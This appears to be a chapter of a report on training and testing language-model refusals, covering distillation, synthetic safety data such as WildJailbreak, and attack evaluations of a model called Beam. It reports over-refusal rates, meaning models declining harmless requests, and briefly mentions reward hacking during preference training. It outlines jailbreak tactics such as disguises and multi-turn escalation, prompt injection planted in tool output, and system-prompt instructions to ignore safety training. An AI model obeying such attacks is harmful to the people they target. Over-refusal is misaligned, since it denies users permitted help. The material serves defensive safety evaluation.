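A developer also has to train one model both to refuse requests and to program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did this in stages. The table gives scores after each stage for mathematics (AIME 2024), competitive programming (Codeforces rating), instruction following (IF-Eval) and general user preference (AlpacaEval 2.0).

| Stage | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions | Preference |
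|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short SFT | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on everything | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Only the last stage rewarded safety directly. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The company used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Reflection also kept the alignment teacher's runs short and regularly checked them against human judgments. Models therefore get much less training in refusal than in programming.

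These four scores rose at every stage, so training in sequence can work well, but they don't show how refusals changed between stages. DeepSeek rated the finished model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with GPT-4o, and considerably better with an external risk-control system.

Each training stage can weaken what earlier stages trained. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how training for reasoning can weaken a model's safety, while restoring safety afterwards can reduce its reasoning ability. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a pipeline with safety training last, just before deployment. This order protects refusals from later training, but the safety training can still weaken the model's other skills. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept their safety gains through later helpfulness training, but notes that most earlier work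 had found the opposite.

Training on everything at once avoids having to choose an order, but the updates for different skills can compete (*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report*, 2026). Averaging the weights of separately trained models has problems too. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving one skill makes another worse. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had switched to training separate experts and combining them through on-policy distillation, which Reflection also used for Beam.

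### Learning from two teachers

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities at each point. The alternative is to train the student on answers that the teacher wrote. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) explains that the teacher's answers cover only situations the teacher got into, whereas the student's own answers also cover the student's mistakes. The drawback is that the student has to keep generating new answers during training.

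Beam's student writes several answers to each task. Let a position $s$ be the task together with the part of an answer written so far. Over all $N$ positions in a batch, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{T(s)}(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{T(s)}$ is the teacher assigned to that answer. Each step used 512 tasks with eight answers per task. There was no other reward. At a single position, the divergence is

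$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)},$$

summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It becomes large when the student gives substantial probability to a token that the teacher considers very unlikely.

Distillation can correct failures that GRPO would miss. Suppose the student opens a harmful answer with a compliant token 1% of the time, the teacher does so 0.1% of the time, and both otherwise open with the same refusal token. All eight of the student's sampled answers may be refusals, and then GRPO provides no training signal. The divergence between student and teacher is still about 0.014, so distillation makes the compliant token less likely even though none of the eight answers opened with it.

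However, the correction applies only at positions the student reaches. If the student almost always refuses at the first token, training rarely covers what to do after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Distillation may therefore strengthen the opening of a refusal but leave the refusal behavior shallow.

A teacher can also lose its ability to correct the student. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, studied self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra instructions to refuse harmful requests. When the teacher took over an unsafe answer that the student had started, it brought the answer back to safety far less often as the unsafe part got longer. Their method begins with short answers and allows longer ones only once the teacher can recover from them at least 75% of the time. It also trains only on tokens related to safety, about 2% of those generated.

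The first number in each cell below is the average share of harmful requests the model handled safely, and the second is the average share of harmless ones it refused.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% / 0.2% | 71.4% / 1.2% | 45.2% / 1.4% |
| SFT (STAR-1) | 88.3% / 22.8% | 92.8% / 13.2% | 92.0% / 29.2% |
| GRPO | 83.7% / 13.4% | 95.1% / 7.4% | 85.4% / 8.2% |
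| Self-distillation | 83.5% / 6.8% | 94.2% / 4.0% | 75.6% / 5.4% |
| EOPSA | 91.2% / 6.2% | 98.1% / 6.2% | 96.1% / 14.6% |

Self-distillation caused less over-refusal than GRPO on every model, but on the 7B model it was also much less safe. EOPSA was the safest throughout, though its over-refusal results were mixed. These results support using distillation to teach refusals, although Reflection trained Beam's teacher separately, unlike the teachers in this study.

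### Which teacher supervises which task

Reflection chose the teacher according to the type of task:

| Tasks | Programming teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Code, mathematics, science, web search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, reasoning only | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, mixed | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following, long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, safety, identity, knowing when to abstain | 0% | 100% |

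Where both teachers share a type of task, the percentages are the chances of each supervising a given answer.

The student also needs a suitable starting point. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that distillation can work poorly when the teacher and student were fine-tuned differently. Reflection first fine-tuned the student on both teachers' SFT data and on answers written by the finished teachers. This alone didn't recover both teachers' abilities, but adding distillation largely did. The merged model scored 80.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 77.7% for the programming teacher. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 40.2%, compared with the same teacher's 43.4%.

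Distillation can also erode skills that no teacher covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes how Nvidia used an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for those skills when training Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Requests to the finished model aren't assigned to a teacher, so the model has to combine what it learned from both, and a harmful request can look like a programming task. Reflection tested for "split-braining", where a merged model switches between its teachers' habits depending on how the prompt looks. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher.

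That test measured whether reasoning persists in a conversation. A more important test for refusals would place harmful requests inside programming work. Reflection's safety tasks do include dangerous tool calls, so the alignment teacher supervised some situations of this kind.

### What merging did to Beam's refusals

Reflection reports that in its conversational safety test, the alignment teacher's refusal of harmful requests, which includes pivots, rose by 8.3% during reinforcement learning, and its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. During merging, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Reflection saw the same pattern across its training iterations.

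These are relative changes, so the net effect comes from multiplying them:

$$1.083 \times 0.956 \approx 1.035, \qquad 0.895 \times 1.099 \approx 0.984.$$

Compared with the SFT model, the merged model would refuse 3.5% more harmful requests and comply with 1.6% fewer harmless ones. This assumes that the changes during merging are relative to the alignment teacher, but Reflection doesn't specify the baseline. If they are relative to the SFT model, the figures are 3.9% more and 0.6% fewer. If they are relative to the student's starting point, which had different fine-tuning data, the two sets of figures can't be combined.

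Under the first assumption, we can work backwards from Beam's final scores of 88.9% and 81.5%. The last two columns show the average of the rates, first weighted equally and then weighted five to one, as in the training tasks.

| Model | Harmful declined | Harmless answered | Equal weight | Five to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 85.9% | 82.9% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Alignment teacher | 93.0% | 74.2% | 83.6% | 89.9% |
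| Merged model | 88.9% | 81.5% | 85.2% | 87.7% |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the model's score when the tasks were weighted as in training, but slightly lowered it when they were weighted equally. The estimates suggest that it mostly made the model more cautious, without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and that merging reversed much of this.

The reversal is surprising because the alignment teacher supervised every safety task during merging. The programming teacher's tendency to complete any task it received may have spread to other requests. The student may also not have fully matched the alignment teacher. Distilling only the alignment teacher into the same student would help separate these explanations.

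Enlarging the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters seems to have improved the trade-off. Over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while the safety pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. If both changes are relative and the smaller teacher refused 30% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, the larger teacher would refuse 15.4% and 87.2%, a gain of 14.6 percentage points on harmless requests and a loss of 2.8 on harmful ones. In the estimates above, reinforcement learning gained 7.1 points on harmful requests and lost 8.7 on harmless ones. The size comparison measures the teacher before merging, so the final model may have kept only part of the benefit.

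## Generating the training data with models

All these training stages need more example answers, ranked pairs and tasks than people can write, so developers have models generate most of them. This synthetic data is cheap and plentiful, but much of the work is filtering out bad samples. Developers can test code samples by running them, but they usually need another model to judge refusals.

### From a seed prompt to a training example

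Reflection's conversation data for Beam, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes them, went through steps that most pipelines share in some form:

1. Reflection took its seed prompts from WildChat, whose real user queries run up to August 2025. Many of them follow the same templates, so it allowed at most three identical prompts per cluster of similar conversations.
2. It spread the conversations over topics, such as finance and entertainment, and over forms, such as brainstorming, casual chat and editing.
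3. A simulated user and an answering model carried on each conversation for between 1 and 32 turns.
4. Reflection cut a conversation off where the assistant repeated an earlier answer word for word, or where a judge found the user's next message unnecessary.
5. Filters removed answers that leaked the system prompt for no good reason, answers containing non-English text, and guesses about live information that the model couldn't look up.

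Reflection often sampled the answers from older checkpoints (saved earlier versions) of Beam, especially where an answer should be based on what Beam has learned. Answers from a model that has learned more could teach Beam to state facts it hasn't learned.

For tool use, Reflection gathered tasks with 1,107 different tools, with an average of about 62 available per task. In 59% of the tasks, the agent also had to question a simulated user, which either followed a script or gave details when asked. Those episodes averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. The simulated user needs information that the agent doesn't have, so Reflection checked that the simulated user could never reveal the expected answer.

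Reflection used a rollout from these tasks as an SFT example only if it got full reward, fitted within 64,000 tokens and passed several graders. It kept at most three rollouts per task. The graders rejected rollouts that contained calls to unknown tools, pointless or repeated calls, or claims that the tools' output didn't support. A rollout in which the model declined the task would normally get no reward, so this filter probably leaves very few refusals in the tool-use examples.

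Some developers simulate the tools as well. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with only the name of a domain, such as flight booking, and builds a working environment with verified tasks. For another part of its tool-use data, a language model reads a tool's documentation and generates realistic output, because live services are too unstable to call at that scale. Another model plays the user, but it runs in the assistant role and receives the agent's replies as user messages. This presumably suits a model trained only as an assistant.

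### Pipelines with almost no human data

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is the best-known early case. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples. Nvidia prompted Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, to list broad topics and then subtopics. Together with some topics that people had collected, these came to 3,000. Mixtral then wrote a question about each topic and made it more specific. It also wrote questions from a list of 12,000 keywords for programming and 17,000 for mathematics.

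Nvidia used half of the human annotations to train a reward model, which then filtered the conversations and ranked the answers. It had first tried a general language model as the judge. On pairs of answers that were hard to tell apart, the general model picked the better one 54% of the time, compared with 87% for the reward model. A small amount of human data can evidently have a large effect if it is used to train the filter.

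Nvidia also repeated this process. It trained a first Nemotron assistant on data generated by Mixtral, then used that assistant, which was better than Mixtral, to generate data for the next one. The first assistant could surpass Mixtral because it started from a stronger base model.

The safety results were weaker. If a real user's prompt had been flagged as unsafe, Nvidia removed it from the SFT data and kept it for preference training. The finished model blocked only some requests for malware, and its "pass rate" on known jailbreaks was below 30%, which seems to mean it resisted fewer than three in ten. A safety classifier found very few unsafe answers to a set of test prompts, but Nvidia warned that the classifier flagged some safe answers and missed some unsafe ones, and that nobody had yet measured these errors against human labels.

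Microsoft's Phi-4 used synthetic text in pretraining as well, where it made up 40% of the tokens. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), post-training then used about 8 billion tokens of generated SFT data and two rounds of DPO. In the second round, GPT-4o labelled about 850,000 pairs of answers, many of which it had helped to write. A category that combines safety examples with questions the model can't answer made up 1.2% of the pairs in the first round and 5.2% in the second.

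By 2025 the emphasis had moved to agents. For Kimi K2, the company Moonshot AI collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes simulated users, a tool simulator that tracks earlier actions, and a judge that checks each rollout against written criteria. Moonshot acknowledged that simulation is imperfect and ran programming tasks in real sandboxes with real tests. For safety, people wrote seed prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud, one model disguised them, a target model answered, and a judge decided whether the disguise had worked.

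Nvidia's recent models show how much these pipelines have grown. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that its pipeline produced 279,116 synthetic customer-service conversations from 838 domains, up from 15,588 from 5 domains for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Safety data also grew from a low level. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists 2,000 safety samples, compared with 2 million on science and 1.5 million conversations. Nemotron 3 Super had about 45,000 safety samples out of more than 7 million.

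To make those 45,000, Nvidia used classifiers to sort each prompt by the kind of response it called for, such as offering a helpline, refusing with a short explanation, or answering only the harmless part of a request. A model then wrote reasoning about the risk and an answer that followed from it, much as in deliberative alignment. Finally, a content-moderation classifier removed any answers it flagged as unsafe.

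*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reused this set and tripled its size by translation. Nvidia translated the samples into six languages, translated the results back into English, and dropped those that differed too much from the original, about 10% to 15% per language. The final set has 45,000 samples in English and 15,000 in each of the other languages. This should help when someone makes a harmful request in Japanese, for example. But translation adds no new kinds of request, and the check tests only the quality of the translation, so a bad refusal stays in the set if it was translated faithfully.

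### Running code and judging refusals

Nvidia also generated about 100,000 samples of CUDA code, which runs on its graphics chips. Models wrote several candidates for each task. The pipeline compiled them, compared their output with the correct numbers, timed the ones that worked and kept the fastest. Because these tests run the code on the chip, they can catch mistakes that the generating model might miss. If the model is wrong about how the chip handles memory, for example, its program will usually crash, give wrong numbers or run slowly.

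A program can check formats in the same way. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), on Nvidia's software for generating data, describes a set of 9,949 verified examples of JSON, a common data format. Training with these examples raised one model's score on a test of JSON output from 80.2% to 86.9%.

When a model writes a bad refusal, or a harmful answer to a request it failed to recognise as harmful, only another model checks the output, and that model has often been trained on similar text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), for instance, describes a safety classifier whose training data include synthetic refusals and jailbreak patterns. If no generator produces a particular way of disguising a harmful request, that disguise could be missing from both the assistant's training data and the classifier's.

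A judge's overall accuracy can hide a high error rate on disguised prompts, which are the cases that matter for robustness. In an example with invented numbers, a generator answers 1,000 harmful prompts, 950 of them plain and 50 disguised. A judge then mislabels 2% of the answers to plain prompts and 40% of the answers to disguised ones. That makes 19 + 20 = 39 mistakes, so the judge is still 96.1% accurate overall.

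The harm from those 20 mistakes depends on which prompts they affect. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the generator complied with 20 of the 50 disguised prompts and refused the other 30. The table shows what would remain after filtering.

| Filter | Harmful answers kept | Refusals kept | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Judge errs independently of the generator | 8 | 18 | 31% |
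| Judge errs on the same 20 prompts | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The judge is 96.1% accurate in both of the last two rows, but if it shares all of the generator's blind spots, filtering the disguised prompts achieves nothing. Real models will fall somewhere between these rows, and a developer can find out where only by having people label a sample of the disguised cases.

Reflection had a similar problem with its office-work tasks, where models from one family both wrote and judged the tasks, with up to ten rounds of revision. It added a filter from a different model family, which voted three times on each task and kept only about 42% of those the first judge had accepted. Some of the rejected tasks were probably fine, but it is hard to believe most were. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not mention a similar second filter for the safety examples.

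The difference between how code and safety data are checked isn't absolute. For Nemotron-4 340B, a language model assessed the correctness of the generated programming examples, and Nvidia kept about 800,000 of them. Conversely, a program can check some safety behavior if the harm is an action, as with Shen's limits on calls to a service. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes training against prompt injection in which the hidden instruction tells the agent to use a particular tool, for example to change a record. A program checks the log and counts the agent as having resisted if it didn't make that call with the attacker's arguments.

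Developers can also partly avoid relying on the judge by starting with requests whose correct response they already know. If a model disguises a plainly harmful request, the correct response is still to decline. Developers then need to check whether the rewritten request is still harmful.

### The case for synthetic safety data

WildJailbreak is an open dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers, generated by models. To build it, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) first searched two large collections of real chats for ways that users try to get around refusals. The search found about 105,000 instances, which were grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. Samples of 500 prompts from three older safety datasets contained only 66 to 84 distinct tactics each.

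GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plainly harmful requests and as many harmless ones that resemble them. Two other models then disguised both kinds, combining two to seven tactics for each harmful request. Filters removed disguised harmful requests that were off topic or no longer harmful. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, and each disguised harmful request was paired with the refusal already written for its plain version.

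The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The table compares this mixture with others. The first three columns of results give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the model refused.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak's disguised requests | Older human-written jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
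|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

These results are very good for plain SFT, and general ability changed little. The full mixture beat the older datasets even on human-written jailbreaks, although the older datasets included some of those. The comparison slightly favors WildJailbreak, because two of the older datasets were built for preference training, and the preferred answer in a pair isn't necessarily a good one to imitate.

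Adding more safety examples also helped. In a smaller experiment with 150,000 general examples, even 2,000 safety examples made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to behave properly on more than 95% of prompts. Paying people to write and answer that many harmful requests would be expensive, and someone would have to spend months reading them. Using a model to generate the data also makes it practical to cover rare subjects and to write a harmless counterpart for every harmful request. On this evidence, a developer who refused to use synthetic safety data would end up with a less robust model.

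### Inherited habits and narrow variety

A student model learns its teacher's refusal behavior even from data that isn't meant for safety training. The general data mixture in the WildJailbreak experiment originally contained some refusals, and removing them raised the share of plain harmful requests the model answered from 20.8% to 59.1%. These refusals were also of poor quality. Some began by refusing and then complied, and training a model to imitate them teaches it to do both.

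A student model could just as easily inherit its teacher's compliance with harmful requests. The conversation data for Nemotron 3 Ultra came from GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, and a reward model picked the best of several answers at each turn. If GLM-5 tends to help with a request that Nvidia would want declined, and the reward model scores thorough answers highly, the compliant answer becomes a training example. Nvidia doesn't report that this happened. It would be hard to notice, because such examples would be mixed in with millions of good ones.

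A model trained on its own outputs doesn't pick up another model's habits, but it keeps its own. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests in the same seven disguises, such as role-play. They used the model's own response to the undisguised request as the training target. This extends existing refusals to new wordings, but it can't teach the model to refuse a request it already complies with when asked plainly.

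Disguising harmless requests too keeps the model from learning the wrong cue. If role-play appears only around harmful requests, the model can fit the data by refusing all role-play. The model trained this way (the "harmful prompts only" row above) stopped nearly all of the dataset's own jailbreaks, but it also refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes and still failed on 36.7% of the older human-written jailbreaks.

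Wu and colleagues tried two ways of training on their data. The first, in two stages of SFT, lowered the average success rate of 15 unfamiliar kinds of attack from 47.2% to 9.7% across three models. On one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 25.7% to 56.0%. The second method also penalises inconsistency. Let $s(x_i)$ be the score of the likeliest refusing token minus that of the likeliest answering token, at the point where the model's response begins. For $K = 3$ disguises of one request, training adds the penalty

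$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(s(x_i) - \bar{s}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the three scores. A further term pushes that average up for harmful requests and down for harmless ones. Attack success fell to 12.4%, nearly as low, and on Qwen over-refusal dropped to 17.4%, below where it started. On the other two models, over-refusal on the same test rose by 8 and 12 points, so the method softens the trade-off without removing it.

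Lack of variety is harder to fix, because a generator keeps producing similar prompts. Nvidia noticed in 2024 that its synthetic prompts were easier than those of real users. Microsoft trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text, excluding rewritten web pages. It beat an earlier Phi model by 12.1 points on a programming test but trailed it by 14.8 on trivia, which requires having read about many different things.

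Training on model-generated jailbreaks may protect a model less well against jailbreaks from other sources. The WildJailbreak model complied with 1.7% of new prompts from the generator that wrote its training data, but with 14.0% of jailbreaks that people had written elsewhere. Before that training, it had failed on the two sets at about the same rate. A developer who tests only on held-out synthetic prompts would see only the 1.7% figure.

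## Testing refusals under attack

Beam's failure rate varies widely between tests. In one of Reflection's agent tests, Beam never took the unsafe action. In another, it complied with a malicious user in 14.5% of runs. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had up to 200 attempts at each scenario, got harmful help at least once in most of the hacking scenarios. These results can all be right because the tests gave the attacker different powers and counted different things as failures.

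### Plain requests and single messages

HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them, whereas Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends each request without an attack, according to the *HarmBench* page from AIMS, a Stanford lab. Two HarmBench scores can therefore measure quite different things. AIMS lists the version without attacks as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between current models.

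Plain requests closely resemble the examples developers use to train refusals, so a good score on them may show only that the model recognises familiar wording. In the WildJailbreak experiment, a model trained only on plain prompts still answered most disguised ones. Plain tests are still worth running, since a model that fails them gives harmful answers even without an attack. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) likewise treated tests of obviously harmful requests as a minimum in *HELM Safety*.

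Testing with disguised requests in single messages isn't enough either. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks spread over several turns on 15 models. The attack success rate (the share of individual attempts that succeed) rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 34.74 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco sells security products, so it has a reason to emphasise the increases, but it also reports the decreases. Because the gaps are large and go in both directions, a tester can't estimate one rate from the other.

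Settings also affect the results. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate by 44.83 points, so buyers should look for results from the configuration they plan to use.

### How Reflection built its conversation test

The conversational part of Reflection's own suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, covers 15 categories of harm, from biological weapons and fraud to copyright and self-harm, with 100 conversations in each. Three outside firms supplied the conversations, which were all written by people. About half are adversarial, meaning the user tries to work around the model's limits. People also labelled every user turn with one of four levels of harm. The examples in the table are invented.

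| Level | Kind of request | Example | Responses that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Clearly harmless | How does a door lock work? | Answer or clarifying question |
| C2 | Sensitive but permissible | I'm locked out of my flat. How can I get in? | Answer or clarifying question |
| C3 | Harmful, with an ambiguous or innocent framing | For my novel, how exactly would a burglar open this model of lock? | Refusal or pivot |
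| C4 | Clearly harmful | My neighbour is away. How do I break in unnoticed? | Refusal or pivot |

The two middle levels, C2 and C3, are the most useful for judging a model. Most models can distinguish C1 from C4 requests by vocabulary alone, but C2 and C3 requests may use the same words and differ only in what the answer would enable someone to do.

In each category, 60 conversations have a single turn, with 15 at each level. The other 40 average three turns and include at least one harmful turn. Reflection runs every conversation three times. This sample is a reasonable size for an overall score but small for a single category. Beam declined 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons and 96.0% of those for sexual content. A gap that wide probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of three points may not. When Reflection compressed Beam's weights to a lower numerical precision,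 the overall rate changed little, from 88.9% to 88.5% or 89.7% depending on the format, yet one category shifted by 3.3 points.

The reported rate is also an average over turns. If a user makes three harmful requests in a conversation and the model refuses twice before giving in, it passes two-thirds of the turns, even though the user got what they wanted. A buyer worried about persistent users would learn more from the share of conversations with no failures.

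Reflection repeated the test with web search on, and with ten hostile instructions in the system or developer prompt, such as one telling the model to ignore its safety training. Search slightly lowered Beam's refusal rate on harmful requests, and the hostile instructions seem to have lowered it more. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write its system prompt, so this attack is realistic for Beam.

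### How far to trust the judge

A language model reads each response and labels it as an answer, refusal, pivot, clarifying question or incoherent text. To check this judge, Reflection had three people independently label 600 responses. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts human agreement at 0.6 on the full set of labels and at 0.8 after merging refusals with pivots. So people often disagreed about whether a response that declined had also helped with something else, but this doesn't affect the score, because refusals and pivots count the same.

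The judge's alpha against the majority human label was also 0.8, with 91.5% raw agreement, so it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. That is a good result for an automatic judge, but the 8.5% disagreement is still large compared with the failure rate being measured, because Beam failed on only 11.1% of harmful requests.

If the 8.5% holds for harmful requests and the human majority is always right, Beam's true failure rate could be as low as 11.1 − 8.5 = 2.6% or as high as 11.1 + 8.5 = 19.6%. The low figure applies if every mistake is a refusal that the judge marked as an answer, and the high figure applies if the reverse is true. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, and publishing the two kinds of error separately would narrow the range considerably. Comparisons between models are less affected if the judge makes similar mistakes on all of them.

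### Attackers who respond to the model

The conversations in Iris are scripts. A real attacker reads the model's reply and changes the next message accordingly.

Reflection's two agent tests of Beam show how much adapting the attack could matter. Both cover 11 of the 15 categories, leaving out hacking and weapons of mass destruction. In the fixed version, Reflection generated ten scenarios per category, each ending at a point where the next step would be unsafe, and sampled Beam's next message three times per scenario. Beam took the unsafe step in none of the 330 samples. In the adaptive version, another model plays the user. It starts with a legitimate task, gradually introduces a harmful goal, and pursues it for up to 15 turns by escalating, narrowing or reframing the request. Over ten runs of each scenario, Beam's average rate of harmful compliance was 14.5%.

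Adaptation doesn't explain all of the difference. The adaptive test also uses different scenarios and a stricter standard, under which one practical step towards the harmful goal can count as a failure even if the model later refuses. But the fixed test could reveal little. None of the 13 models Reflection tested exceeded 7.3% on it, while their adaptive rates ranged from 4.4% to 52.7%.

Zero failures in 330 samples is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the samples were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 0.9% would show no failures about one time in 20. An attacker with 200 independent attempts against that model would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

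Prompt injection gives a similar contrast. Reflection used a fixed template to plant a message posing as the user in a tool's output. Beam carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of 949 episodes in one simulated environment and 3.6% of 560 in another. With the short written policy in Mirror, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Reflection notes that the figures cover only this fixed attack, not attackers who adapt to the model or the policy.

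Gray Swan's attacker did adapt. It wrote its own injections for 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents, and found a working injection for most of the sessions. Gray Swan ran the sessions in other agent software, so the results don't show how well Mirror's policy would have held up. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker against Anthropic's Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking Beam against others.

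### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Two rates can summarise an attack with repeated attempts. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at scenario $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. With $m$ scenarios and $n$ attempts at each, the attack success rate and the break rate are

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}, \qquad \text{BR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j a_{ij}.$$

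The break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. It can only rise as the attacker makes more attempts, so it is meaningless unless the number of attempts is also given.

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the expected break rate after $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For 200 attempts, this gives the earlier figures of 87% when $p$ is 1% and 18% when $p$ is 0.1%. In practice, some scenarios are much easier to break than others, so the same attack success rate can correspond to a very different break rate. The table still assumes that attempts within each scenario are independent.

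| How a 1% attack success rate arises | Break rate after 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% chance in every scenario | 87% |
| 2% chance in half of the scenarios, none in the rest | 49% |
| 20% chance in one scenario in 20, none in the rest | 5% |

The model in the bottom row has a few serious weaknesses that a developer might find and fix, while the model in the top row is slightly weak everywhere, which is much harder to repair. Publishing the success rate for each scenario would let buyers tell the two kinds of model apart.

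Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and only 1,179 people, roughly one in four, had any success. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attackers as well as the model, and a low rate may mean that most of the attackers had little skill.

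### Gray Swan's tests of Beam

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is a set of models trained on many attack strategies, including techniques people used in Gray Swan's public contests. Shade has 200 attempts, each a single message, and can spread them over several conversations.

| Domain | Scenarios | Result for Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 50 | Fewer than half broken |
| Chemical weapons | 50 | Fewer than half broken |
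| Hacking (text only) | 100 | Most could be broken |
| Influence operations and general harmful content | 50 | Most could be broken |
| Prompt injection | 85 | Most could be broken |

Reflection warns that the low success rate of individual attempts offers little reassurance, because Shade is designed to explore many approaches, including many that fail. The break rate is a better guide to the risk from a determined attacker.

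The standard for a successful attack also differs from the one in Iris. For a biological scenario, a judge scores each response on five or six criteria worth 18 points in total, and a response needs at least 13 points to count as a break. The criteria include the specific practical details an attacker would need, so a vague or partial answer doesn't count. The high break rates are therefore more serious than a similar share of "answered" labels would be.

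Two things limit what a buyer can conclude. With 50 scenarios, a measured break rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers want. And 46 of the 100 hacking scenarios are dual-use, meaning defenders may have good reasons to ask for the same help. A break on one of these isn't necessarily a mistake, so a separate figure for the 54 malicious scenarios would be more informative.

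### Testing the model or the whole service

Testing a closed model through its interface measures the model's trained-in refusals and the provider's filters together. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests models this way and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is a useful measure because it can be compared with an attacker's budget, but it doesn't show how much of a model's resistance comes from its trained-in refusals and how much from the filters.

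The most ambitious public comparison so far is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched on 1 December 2026 with charts covering 56 models. It combines five evaluations:

- **FORTRESS-AA:** expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, with harmless counterparts.
- **CyberSecEval-AA:** requests related to hacking.
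- **Iris Safety-AA:** a version of Reflection's test.
- **OR-Bench-AA:** a test of over-refusal.
- **AA-Safety-Adversarial:** the firm's own test of whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests, $R$, with the compliance rate on harmless ones, $C$, in a mean that gives refusal more weight. In an ordinary weighted average, the score would be

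$$S = wR + (1-w)C, \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

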